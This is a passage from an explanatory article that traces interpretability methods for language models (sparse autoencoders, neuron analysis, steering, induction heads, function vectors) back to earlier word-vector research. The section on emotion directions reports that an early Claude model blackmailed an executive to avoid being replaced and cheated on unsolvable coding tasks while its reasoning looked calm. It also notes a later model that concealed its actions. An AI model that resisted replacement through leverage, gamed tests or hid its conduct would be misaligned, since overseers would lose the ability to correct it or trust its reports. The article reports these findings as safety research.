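Arora and colleagues' solution was to find one dictionary for the whole vocabulary. *Trousers* and *waistcoat* also need a clothing direction, and *wires* needs one for cables, so the program can't choose directions to suit *tie* alone. The five atoms it found for *tie* had these nearest words:

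| Atom | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| Clothing | trousers, blouse, waistcoat |
| Sports seasons | season, teams, winning |
| Match results | scoreline, goalless, equaliser |
| Cables | wires, cables, wiring |
| Opera | operatic, soprano, mezzo |

The opera atom is probably a mistake, and Arora and colleagues warned that the last atom or two often are.

In another test, the program received an ambiguous word and 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick the senses that belonged to the word. When it picked four, 65 percent of its choices were right and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well.

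Arora and colleagues wrote in 2016 that word senses lie in "linear superposition". Six years later, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used the same word for features in neural networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When features were rarely active, a network could store five features in two dimensions by arranging them as the corners of a regular pentagon.

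The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If the corners are labeled A to E in order and only A is active, the result is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbors B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A threshold above 0.31 then leaves only A. But if A and C are both active, their sum points exactly at B. The result is 0.62 for B and only 0.19 for A and C, so the network reads B instead of A and C. The arrangement works as long as such features are seldom active together.

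In both cases, a vector is a sum of overlapping directions, drawn from a set larger than the number of dimensions. The senses of *tie* add up because training averages over many sentences, and they would do so even if the space had unlimited dimensions. In the small networks, by contrast, features share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions. The vector for *tie* also contains all of its senses in every context, while an activation contains only the features of the current text.

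Work on word vectors had already shown that vectors hold more nameable directions than dimensions, and that sparse coding can recover those directions. Toy Models added an account of when a network will store features this way and how it limits the interference between them. Earlier work on word vectors appears to contain no such account.

### Spotting the odd word out

Subramanian and colleagues used feature norms to motivate making SPINE's codes sparse and non-negative. People describe a concept with a few properties that it has, and rarely mention those it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

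They then measured whether the dimensions made sense to people, using word intrusion, a test other researchers had developed for topic models. For a given dimension, they took the four words with the highest values and added an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. The intruder also had to be in the top 10 percent of some other dimension, so that it wouldn't stand out by being obscure. Three online workers tried to pick the intruder, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers chose one of their answers at random.

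The test covered 300 of SPINE's 1,000 dimensions, chosen at random. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

The original dimensions are barely better than chance, as we would expect if single coordinates are arbitrary. With SPINE, the dimensions for *internet* cover software, social media and telephone networks. Those for *remote* include one about villages and one about buttons and passwords, so the method also separates senses.

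The gap between SPINE and the older method is less certain. Faruqui and colleagues reported that their sparse vectors raised accuracy from 57 to 71 percent, but they tested only the 25 dimensions with the most variance in each set of vectors, and they included two sets besides GloVe and word2vec. The two methods were also tuned differently. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for an automatic measure of whether top words belong together, which is close to what the test measures, while Faruqui and colleagues tuned theirs for word similarity. According to Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues had already reached 92 percent in 2012, compared with 46 percent for singular value decomposition.

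A useless code can also get a high score. If SPINE had one dimension per word, each dimension would be perfectly clear, but the code would no longer show what words have in common. Subramanian and colleagues found that dictionaries of 2,000 or more directions were easier to interpret but did much worse on practical tasks.

Researchers usually score SAE features by giving a language model a feature's automatically written description and some new texts, and having it predict where the feature will be active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of test for single neurons in 2023. It is stricter than word intrusion in that it requires a description of what the feature represents, and that description has to predict the feature's activity on new text. In word intrusion, workers may spot the intruder without being able to say what the other four words share.

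It is more lenient in another respect. A feature that is active only on the word *music* would get an excellent score, although finding it requires only a list of words. Such a feature would pass word intrusion less easily, because that test needs four different words that belong together.

### Deriving the loss from a topic model

The dimensions that people identify in word vectors are mostly topics, such as food or sports. Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that SAE features are also best understood as topics, and they derive the SAE loss from a topic model.

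Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei and colleagues published in 2003, describes a document as a mixture of topics, such as 70 percent sports and 30 percent politics. To generate each word, it draws a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. The document's expected word counts are therefore a weighted sum of the topics' word frequencies.

Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. Each draw picks a topic $k$ and adds a vector close to that topic's direction $\mu_k$, multiplied by a random strength. The embedding $x$ is the sum of all these contributions plus noise. They then make three assumptions:

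- There are very many contributions and each is very small.
- All the contributions from a topic point in the same direction.
- The total strengths of different topics are independent of each other.

The embedding is then $x = Wa$ plus noise, where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $a_k \ge 0$ is the total strength of topic $k$. To find the most probable $a$ for a given embedding, we minimize the negative logarithm of its probability. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, it contributes a squared error. If the sum of all strengths follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$, it contributes $\beta$ times that sum, which equals the L1 norm because no entry is negative. With all divisions of the total among topics equally likely beforehand, the result is

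$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert a\rVert_1 .$$

This is the SAE loss, but one step of the derivation is shaky. Girrbach and Akata treat the topic shares in an embedding as equal to the document's underlying shares. They justify this for large values of a parameter $\kappa$, but the exponential distribution requires $\kappa = 1$.

They conclude that SAE features are themes that jointly explain an embedding rather than means of controlling a model, which would help explain why steering with them often disappoints. The derivation doesn't establish this, because the same loss follows if the strengths are independent and exponentially distributed, whether the directions represent topics, grammatical categories, steps in a calculation or anything else. It does show that a model of topics is one sufficient reason to use this loss, and researchers already had a version of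 that model for word counts in 2003.

Features can improve on word counts as input to a topic model. *Model Directions, Not Words* counts how often each SAE feature is strongly active in a document and runs LDA on these counts. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, LDA on words found a religious topic and two broad poetic ones. LDA on features found topics about religion, history and race. Across eight collections of text, a language model judge consistently preferred the topics built from features. The features come from a model that reads words in context, so they can represent tone and style as well as vocabulary.

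### Unstable dictionaries and untrained networks

If the directions in a dictionary are real parts of a space, two training runs should find the same directions. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, trained SPINE twice and found an overlap of only 7 percent between the top five dimensions. They also explain that an L1 penalty can cause instability because, when several candidates are nearly interchangeable, it favors using one of them but doesn't determine which.

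Arora and colleagues got more consistent results when they reran sparse coding from different random starting points, finding close matches for a large fraction of the atoms. Merging two dictionaries and removing duplicates left about as many atoms as one dictionary had, so they settled on 2,000. They discarded about 100 atoms as meaningless.

SAEs trained on language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs with 131,072 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different starting points, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Features that appear in only one run may still be easy to name, so a list of one SAE's features is best read as one of many possible descriptions of the layer.

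A more basic control is to train SAEs on a transformer with random weights. Their features get automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers. One possible reason is that the text itself consists of sparse, overlapping features, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. For example, it still gives every token its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for *music* even though the network has learned nothing about music.

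Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score over a whole dictionary doesn't show how many. Static word vectors create the same difficulty for probes.

This problem affects word vectors less. If the vectors were random, the top four words on a dimension should have nothing in common, and people would find the intruder only by luck.

### Context, scale and computation

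In a model's activations, unlike in static word vectors, the same word has a different vector in each sentence, so sparse coding can find features that depend on context. Klindt and colleagues point to studies from 2019 and 2021 that applied sparse coding to transformers such as BERT before Anthropic did. In the 2021 study, Yun and colleagues analyzed all the layers together and found features that respond to repeated patterns in a text. A dictionary of static vectors could not contain such a feature, because whether something is a repetition depends on the preceding text.

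The dictionaries also differ in size. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, while SPINE had 1,000. More computing power only partly explains the difference. A static model has one vector per word, so a dictionary with one direction for each of SPINE's 15,000 training words could reproduce all their vectors. A language model produces new activation vectors in each new context, so a larger dictionary can keep capturing finer distinctions.

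Features in context do not always add up as the equation $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$ suggests. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding *yellow* should add features for the color and keep those for the shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each, looking only at the features active on the noun. Adding adjectives switched off some of the features active for the noun alone. In an artificial data set they built from known directions, sufficiently large SAEs behaved as expected, so the method can work when the data are simple sums.

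Bolik and colleagues also tested whether words that share features tend to be words people put in the same category. Shared features matched human categories no better than cosines between the original activations did. They were almost unrelated to typicality, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Features that are easy to name individually therefore don't necessarily combine into human-like concepts.

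The most important addition is the link to computation. A direction in a table of word vectors doesn't do anything, but a feature in a language model can affect later layers. SAEs are awkward for tracing these effects. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, an SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. They therefore trained transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict a feedforward part's output from its input:

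$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d z + b_d)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

A researcher can then use the code $z$ in place of the calculation and trace which earlier features activate which later ones. Anthropic (2025) describes features as the building blocks of a model's computations, and circuits as the processes by which those features interact.

Sparse features that depend on context extend the earlier results on word vectors. Tracing computation from one feature to another has no earlier counterpart, because a table of word vectors has no computation to trace.

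### Back to single neurons

All of this assumes that a network's own units are hard to interpret. In a transformer's feedforward layers, these units are neurons. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation. Anthropic's 2023 work started from the observation that many neurons respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

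In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and previously helped study Inception v1 at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been interpretable. Cammarata blames weak tools and problems in the architecture, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design. The improved model is no larger and uses the same training data.

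The essay makes a similar claim about language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up with measurements on a Qwen model that has 35 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. The parts selected for a token contain 4,096 neurons. Setting all but the strongest 320 to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

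This figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent increase in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent, well above the 7.8 percent in the Qwen model. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons needed per token rises, and is about twenty times higher in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many behind a single prediction to follow.

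Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes neurons active. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels. It adds *John* in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts simultaneously in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

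Whether the *John* neuron has a single job depends on the definition. By Shone and Dunlap's measure the neuron is consistent, because it promotes the same word in both cases. But the two Johns are different people, and a researcher interested in religion would want to keep them apart.

Neurons may also rival SAE features in sparsity. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons describe a model's behavior about as sparsely as SAE features do, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

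The reception has been mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations, so results on ordinary text may be too encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is putting less effort into decomposing whole models and more into immediate safety work.

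The neuron findings have no earlier counterpart in work on word vectors, for a mathematical reason. Rotating all the vectors in word2vec leaves its training objective unchanged, so training doesn't favor coordinates that are individually meaningful. Rotating a layer of neurons would change what the network computes, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. Training can therefore give individual neurons a meaning.

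## Interventions on concept directions

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a language model by changing an activation along that direction and checking whether the model writes something different. A table of word vectors has no behavior to change, so causal evidence is the first clear difference between the two fields. But researchers had edited word vectors with the same formulas years earlier and had already encountered one of the main difficulties.

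### Adding and removing a direction

Take an activation $h$ and a concept direction $d$ of length 1. Steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d .$$

In the example with animals, *alligator* was at (5, 5), the danger axis was (0.6, 0.8), and its danger score was 7. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ moves *alligator* to (6.2, 6.6) and raises its score to 9. Ablation moves it from (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers its score to zero.

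Adding or removing a concept direction is simple arithmetic that also works on LSA vectors, but only a language model has further layers that turn the edited vector into a prediction. Researchers can therefore test whether adding more of the direction (steering) is enough to change the model's output, and whether the output depends on the direction by removing it (ablation).

### Removing gender from word vectors

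Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, ablated a gender direction in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which had completed the analogy in the title. They estimated the direction from pairs such as *she* and *he*, then set the projection on it to zero for words that are not gendered by definition, such as *nurse*, but not for words like *queen*. They also made the neutral words equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. In their tests, these changes significantly reduced stereotypes, and the vectors still solved analogies.

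"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) proposes editing word vectors to change how software behaves. In its hypothetical example, a search engine uses word vectors to find computer science students and ranks John's page above Mary's because the vectors for computing terms are closer to those for male names. Editing the vectors would change the ranking. Word vectors can therefore affect behavior, but only through a program that someone builds around them. In a language model, the vectors and the layers that use them are trained together, so an edit can reveal something about what the model learned.

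Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information in word embeddings remained after the gender direction was ablated. *Nurse* is then no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Ablation changes each vector along one direction and leaves most similarities between words almost unchanged.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested word vectors that had been edited to remove a gender direction. They took the 500 words that had leaned most toward male before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most toward female, and clustered the edited vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the leanings of 4,000 other words with 88.9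 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent. Another method trains GloVe to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which the user then deletes. With those vectors, the classifier was still 96.5 percent accurate.

Removal can be just as incomplete in a language model. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from static word vectors. A new probe could still predict latitude and longitude from the remainder, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 to 0.39, down from 0.88. Language models also have attention, which static word vectors lack, so if a researcher ablates a direction at one token and one layer, later layers can bring the same information back from other tokens. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

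### Sentiment, truth and the Golden Gate Bridge

An ablation is more informative when it has an effect. In 2023, Curt Tigges and colleagues ablated a direction for positive and negative sentiment, and the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. If guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, for example, a model that started at 90 percent would fall to about 60 percent.

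Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and shifting activations along it made a model treat false statements as true. Barenholtz cites later findings that truth probes fail to generalize in basic ways, so the direction may not represent truth in general. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models with their pain direction, the models wrote about being worthless and having failed, and some chose actions that would delete a user's photos or the model's own weights.

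The best-known intervention used an SAE feature. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

This method is called clamping, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out its steps. The SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses the activation $x$ by an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The researcher sets the code's entry $z_f$ for the chosen feature to a fixed value $\alpha$, decodes the altered code and adds the error back. Since the decoder only adds up directions, everything else cancels:

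$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f .$$

Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature's contribution.

### Comparing ways to steer

The usual way to find a steering direction is to average the activations for texts that contain a concept and subtract the average for texts that don't:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h .$$

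This is called difference-in-means, and Barenholtz traces such directions to the subtraction of static word vectors.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method with SAE features and several others in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features. For each concept, they collected 144 training texts, half of which contained it. They then tested whether the steered model included the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

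A language model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score 0, so a fluent answer about bridges that ignores the question gets 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the methods on the other half.

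They also tested how well each method detects a concept in new texts, measured by AUC.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
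| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not possible |

Difference-in-means beat SAE features at both tasks. In steering, however, both were far behind prompting, which simply instructs the model to include the concept.

The detection and steering scores in the table are surprisingly unrelated. A linear probe is among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Using the training texts to choose an SAE feature greatly improved detection but not steering. One reason may be the difference that Garg and colleagues pointed out between the direction used to read a concept and the direction in which it is stored. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation, but the second coordinate also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A probe will mostly use the first coordinate, so its direction will be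 close to (1, 0). Difference-in-means will recover roughly (1, 1), because the unrelated variation averages out.

Detection is also weak evidence about language models in particular, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues included this classifier because machine-written texts contain telltale words.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the SAE features had poor automatic labels. They labeled features using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature is labeled *baseball*, for example, if it is active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, these features steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

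Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, since the tags are common topics with simple names and prompting also scored higher on them. The LoRA and difference-in-means scores come from AxBench's own concepts, so it is unclear whether well-labeled SAE features would beat difference-in-means on the same topics. The study does support the labels, because features chosen only by when they are active usually also promoted the right topic, a result that surprised Jørgensen and Hansen.

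They consider prompting an unfair competitor because developers train these models to follow instructions. They call feature steering "controlled damage". A prompt doesn't identify anything inside the model, so losing to one matters little for interpretability. Losing to difference-in-means matters more, because AxBench's SAEs offered no advantage over subtracting one average from another when the concept was chosen in advance.

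### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering can also affect decisions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarizes how Sofroniew and colleagues made directions for 171 emotions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similar emotions have similar directions, and the main axes roughly match valence and arousal. Much of this structure was already known from ratings and word vectors, and static vectors can also identify the emotions in such stories.

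Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios that differ only in a number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction becomes more active just before Claude replies, and "calm" becomes less active. In an average of word vectors, replacing one number with another shifts the result by the same amount whatever the other words are. The average might change with large numbers in general, but it can't reflect that 8,000 milligrams is a dangerous amount of Tylenol and a harmless amount of flour.

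These scenarios only show what researchers can read from activations. To test for effects on behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Steering with an emotion while Claude read an option changed its preference for that option, and pleasant emotions increased it.

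In another test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from emails that a different AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time, although the released version rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "anger" also led to more blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

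The results were similar for programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Strengthening the "desperate" direction increased cheating by about as much as weakening the "calm" direction. Weakening "calm" filled the model's text with outbursts in capital letters, but when "desperate" was strengthened, the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, so a reader would have had no warning of the cheating.

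None of these effects has a counterpart in work on word vectors. Outside Anthropic, researchers have so far reproduced the geometry more than the effects. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes all its evidence as observational, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) lists steering as the most direct next step. The latter also found that the valence axis rotates from layer to layer, so a direction from one layer may not work in another. But *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama and Qwen models along emotion axes steadily shifted the tone of their text. The results on blackmail and cheating come from Anthropic's experiments on its own model.

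### Whether the label is right

A direction can change behavior for reasons unrelated to its name. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records how few options remain, and the second records how emotional the text is. Stories about desperate characters are high on both, so difference-in-means might give (2, 1) as the "desperate" direction. If cheating depends only on the first coordinate, adding (2, 1) will still increase it, even though emotion has no effect. The spillover between rating scales works the same way.

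In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that something like this may be true of Claude. On this view, the model represents situations, such as running out of options or having a clear path to a goal. The emotion directions capture part of these representations because people describe such situations in emotional language.

Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering that model with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while negative emotions made them less common. A direction for a perfectionist persona, which is not an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. The shared effect is suggestive, but the two directions could have produced it in different ways.

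Another episode is less convincing. As the model struggled to prove something unprovable, "desperate" rose, then fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. "Satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people often feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

Peiris proposes deciding between the two views by applying the emotion directions to episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic's report analyzes these episodes with SAE features, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but gives no results for emotions. If the emotion directions were inactive in those episodes, monitoring a model for desperation would miss some of its most worrying behavior. An intervention could test this more directly. In the made-up example, a researcher would steer with (2, 0)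 and (0, 1) separately and see which increases cheating.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the word *emotion* on the grounds that in animals and people, an emotion reorganizes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's directions only adjust its output. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything, and their steering results would still hold if the directions were called something else.

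### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Even a correctly labeled direction might do nothing in ordinary use, because later layers respond to many changes in their input, including changes that never occur in real text. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum made the model claim to be the bridge, but the feature never reaches that level on its own, so the result doesn't show what the feature does at normal strength. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made models worse at following instructions, which suggests that large edits also disrupt behavior other than the one being steered.

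Smaller edits, within the range that occurs in ordinary text, are better evidence. A comparison with random directions of the same length also helps, because any sufficiently large push may change an answer. The evidence is stronger still if the direction becomes active at the relevant moment without steering. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" direction spiked as the unsteered model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided to use the affair. The spike alone could be a side effect of the decision, and steering alone could produce an artificial effect, but together they make it plausible that the direction contributes to blackmail in normal operation.

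Ablating "desperate" in otherwise normal runs would be a more direct test. If the blackmail rate fell well below 22 percent, while ablating random directions left it unchanged, the model must have been relying on something along that direction. A rate that stayed at 22 percent would be harder to interpret, because the model might still have the same information elsewhere, as the word vectors did after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from them.

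## Studies of computation in context

Steering can show that later layers respond to a direction, but not how they use it. Researchers who study computation try to trace the steps a model takes from prompt to answer. A table of word vectors has no such steps, so these findings are the most likely to be new. However, researchers in distributional semantics had already tried to combine word vectors to represent the meanings of phrases and sentences, and some of their methods resemble what others later found inside language models.

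### Combining word vectors before transformers

The simplest vector for a sentence is the sum of its word vectors. This sum is the same for *the dog bit the man* and *the man bit the dog*. It also uses the same vector for *ran* in *the horse ran* and *the color ran*, even though the verb has a different meaning in each.

Walter Kintsch's 2001 paper *Predication* addresses the second problem using LSA vectors. For *the horse ran*, the program collects many words close to *ran*, keeps the few that are also related to *horse*, and adds their vectors to those for *horse* and *ran*. This moves the result toward *gallop*, and the same procedure moves *the color ran* toward *dissolve*. Word vectors could therefore adapt to context by 2001, but only for short phrases, and someone had to specify which word was the predicate.

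In 2008, Mitchell and Lapata compared two ways of combining word vectors: adding them, and multiplying them coordinate by coordinate, which emphasizes what the words have in common. Multiplication better matched human judgments about verbs in context, with a correlation of 0.17 compared with 0.04 for addition. The correlation between different people's judgments was only about 0.40. Both methods ignore word order.

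In 2010, Baroni and Zamparelli proposed representing a noun as a vector and an adjective as a matrix that turns the noun's vector into a vector for the whole phrase. They estimated each matrix by regression, using phrases common enough to have their own vectors. This gave adjectives and nouns different roles, but every adjective needed its own matrix and many example phrases. A verb with a subject and an object would need a three-way array of numbers.

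Smolensky had published a general solution to the word-order problem in 1990. It multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role and adds up the results. Suppose *dog* is (3, 1), *man* is (1, 2), the role of biter is (1, 0) and the role of bitten is (0, 1). *The dog bit the man* becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

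Multiplying this matrix by the biter role, (1, 0), gives (3, 1), which is *dog*. If the man bites the dog, the columns change places, whereas adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) in both cases. The matrix is larger than the original vectors, however, and grows with every level of nesting. Plate's version from the 1990s uses a different kind of multiplication, circular convolution, which keeps the size constant but makes the retrieved words noisy. In 2007, Jones and Mewhort used this operation to add information about word order to vectors learned from text, though each word still had only one vector.

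In all this work, a researcher chose the operation and assigned roles where they mattered. In the studies of language models, researchers try to find out which operations a network learns on its own.

### Copying with induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made one such operation well known. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C. Two kinds of attention head have to cooperate:

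1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The activation at C therefore also records that the token before it was B.
2. At the second B, an induction head searches for a position that has B recorded as its previous token. It finds C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

A model that averages static vectors would predict whatever usually appears near the words in its input, regardless of their order. Suppose the task is to predict the token that followed the last token's earlier occurrence. The right continuation of A B C A B is then C, and that of A C B A B is A. Both sequences contain the same tokens the same number of times and end in B, so any method that uses only the average and the last token must give them the same answer.

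The behavior of induction heads has a precedent outside distributional semantics. From about 1990, some speech recognition programs included a cache that made recently used words more likely. Engineers built that cache by hand, whereas induction heads develop quite suddenly during training. In small models without feedforward parts, removing the induction heads damages the model's ability to learn from its prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

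Adler and colleagues replaced attention with its average in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all three, this began to worsen predictions at the same point in training, around when induction heads form. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with averaged attention all three did about equally badly. Most of the benefit of size therefore seems to depend on computation that averaged attention can't reproduce.

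### Tasks inferred from examples

If a prompt pairs *hot* with *cold* and *tall* with *short*, then ends with *early*, a language model will probably answer *late*. It has inferred the task from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a vector that represents such a task.

In "Function Vectors in Large Language Models", researchers gave GPT-J prompts with ten examples of a task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They ran the model on these shuffled prompts while replacing one head's output with its average from the original prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the ten heads, out of 448, that raised this probability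 most.

Adding a task's function vector to an activation about a third of the way through GPT-J makes the model perform the task without any examples. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

The closest word2vec equivalent of a function vector is the average offset between example pairs, such as countries and their capitals. But no single offset can turn words into their opposites in both directions. If adding $v$ to *hot* gives *cold*, and adding $v$ to *cold* gives *hot*, then $2v = 0$, so $v$ does nothing. Adding the antonym function vector nevertheless produced the correct opposite 48 percent of the time. The vector had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that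 it triggers a computation in the layers that follow.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tests whether a function vector merely makes certain words more likely. The vector for capitals does favor *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris*. But a vector constructed to favor the same top 100 words as the antonym vector reached only 5 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent for the antonym vector itself.

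Function vectors can sometimes form parallelograms of their own. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list," Todd and colleagues calculated

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}} .$$

The table compares such combinations with two alternatives on GPT-J.

| Task for the last word in a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Function vector from examples | Combined vector |
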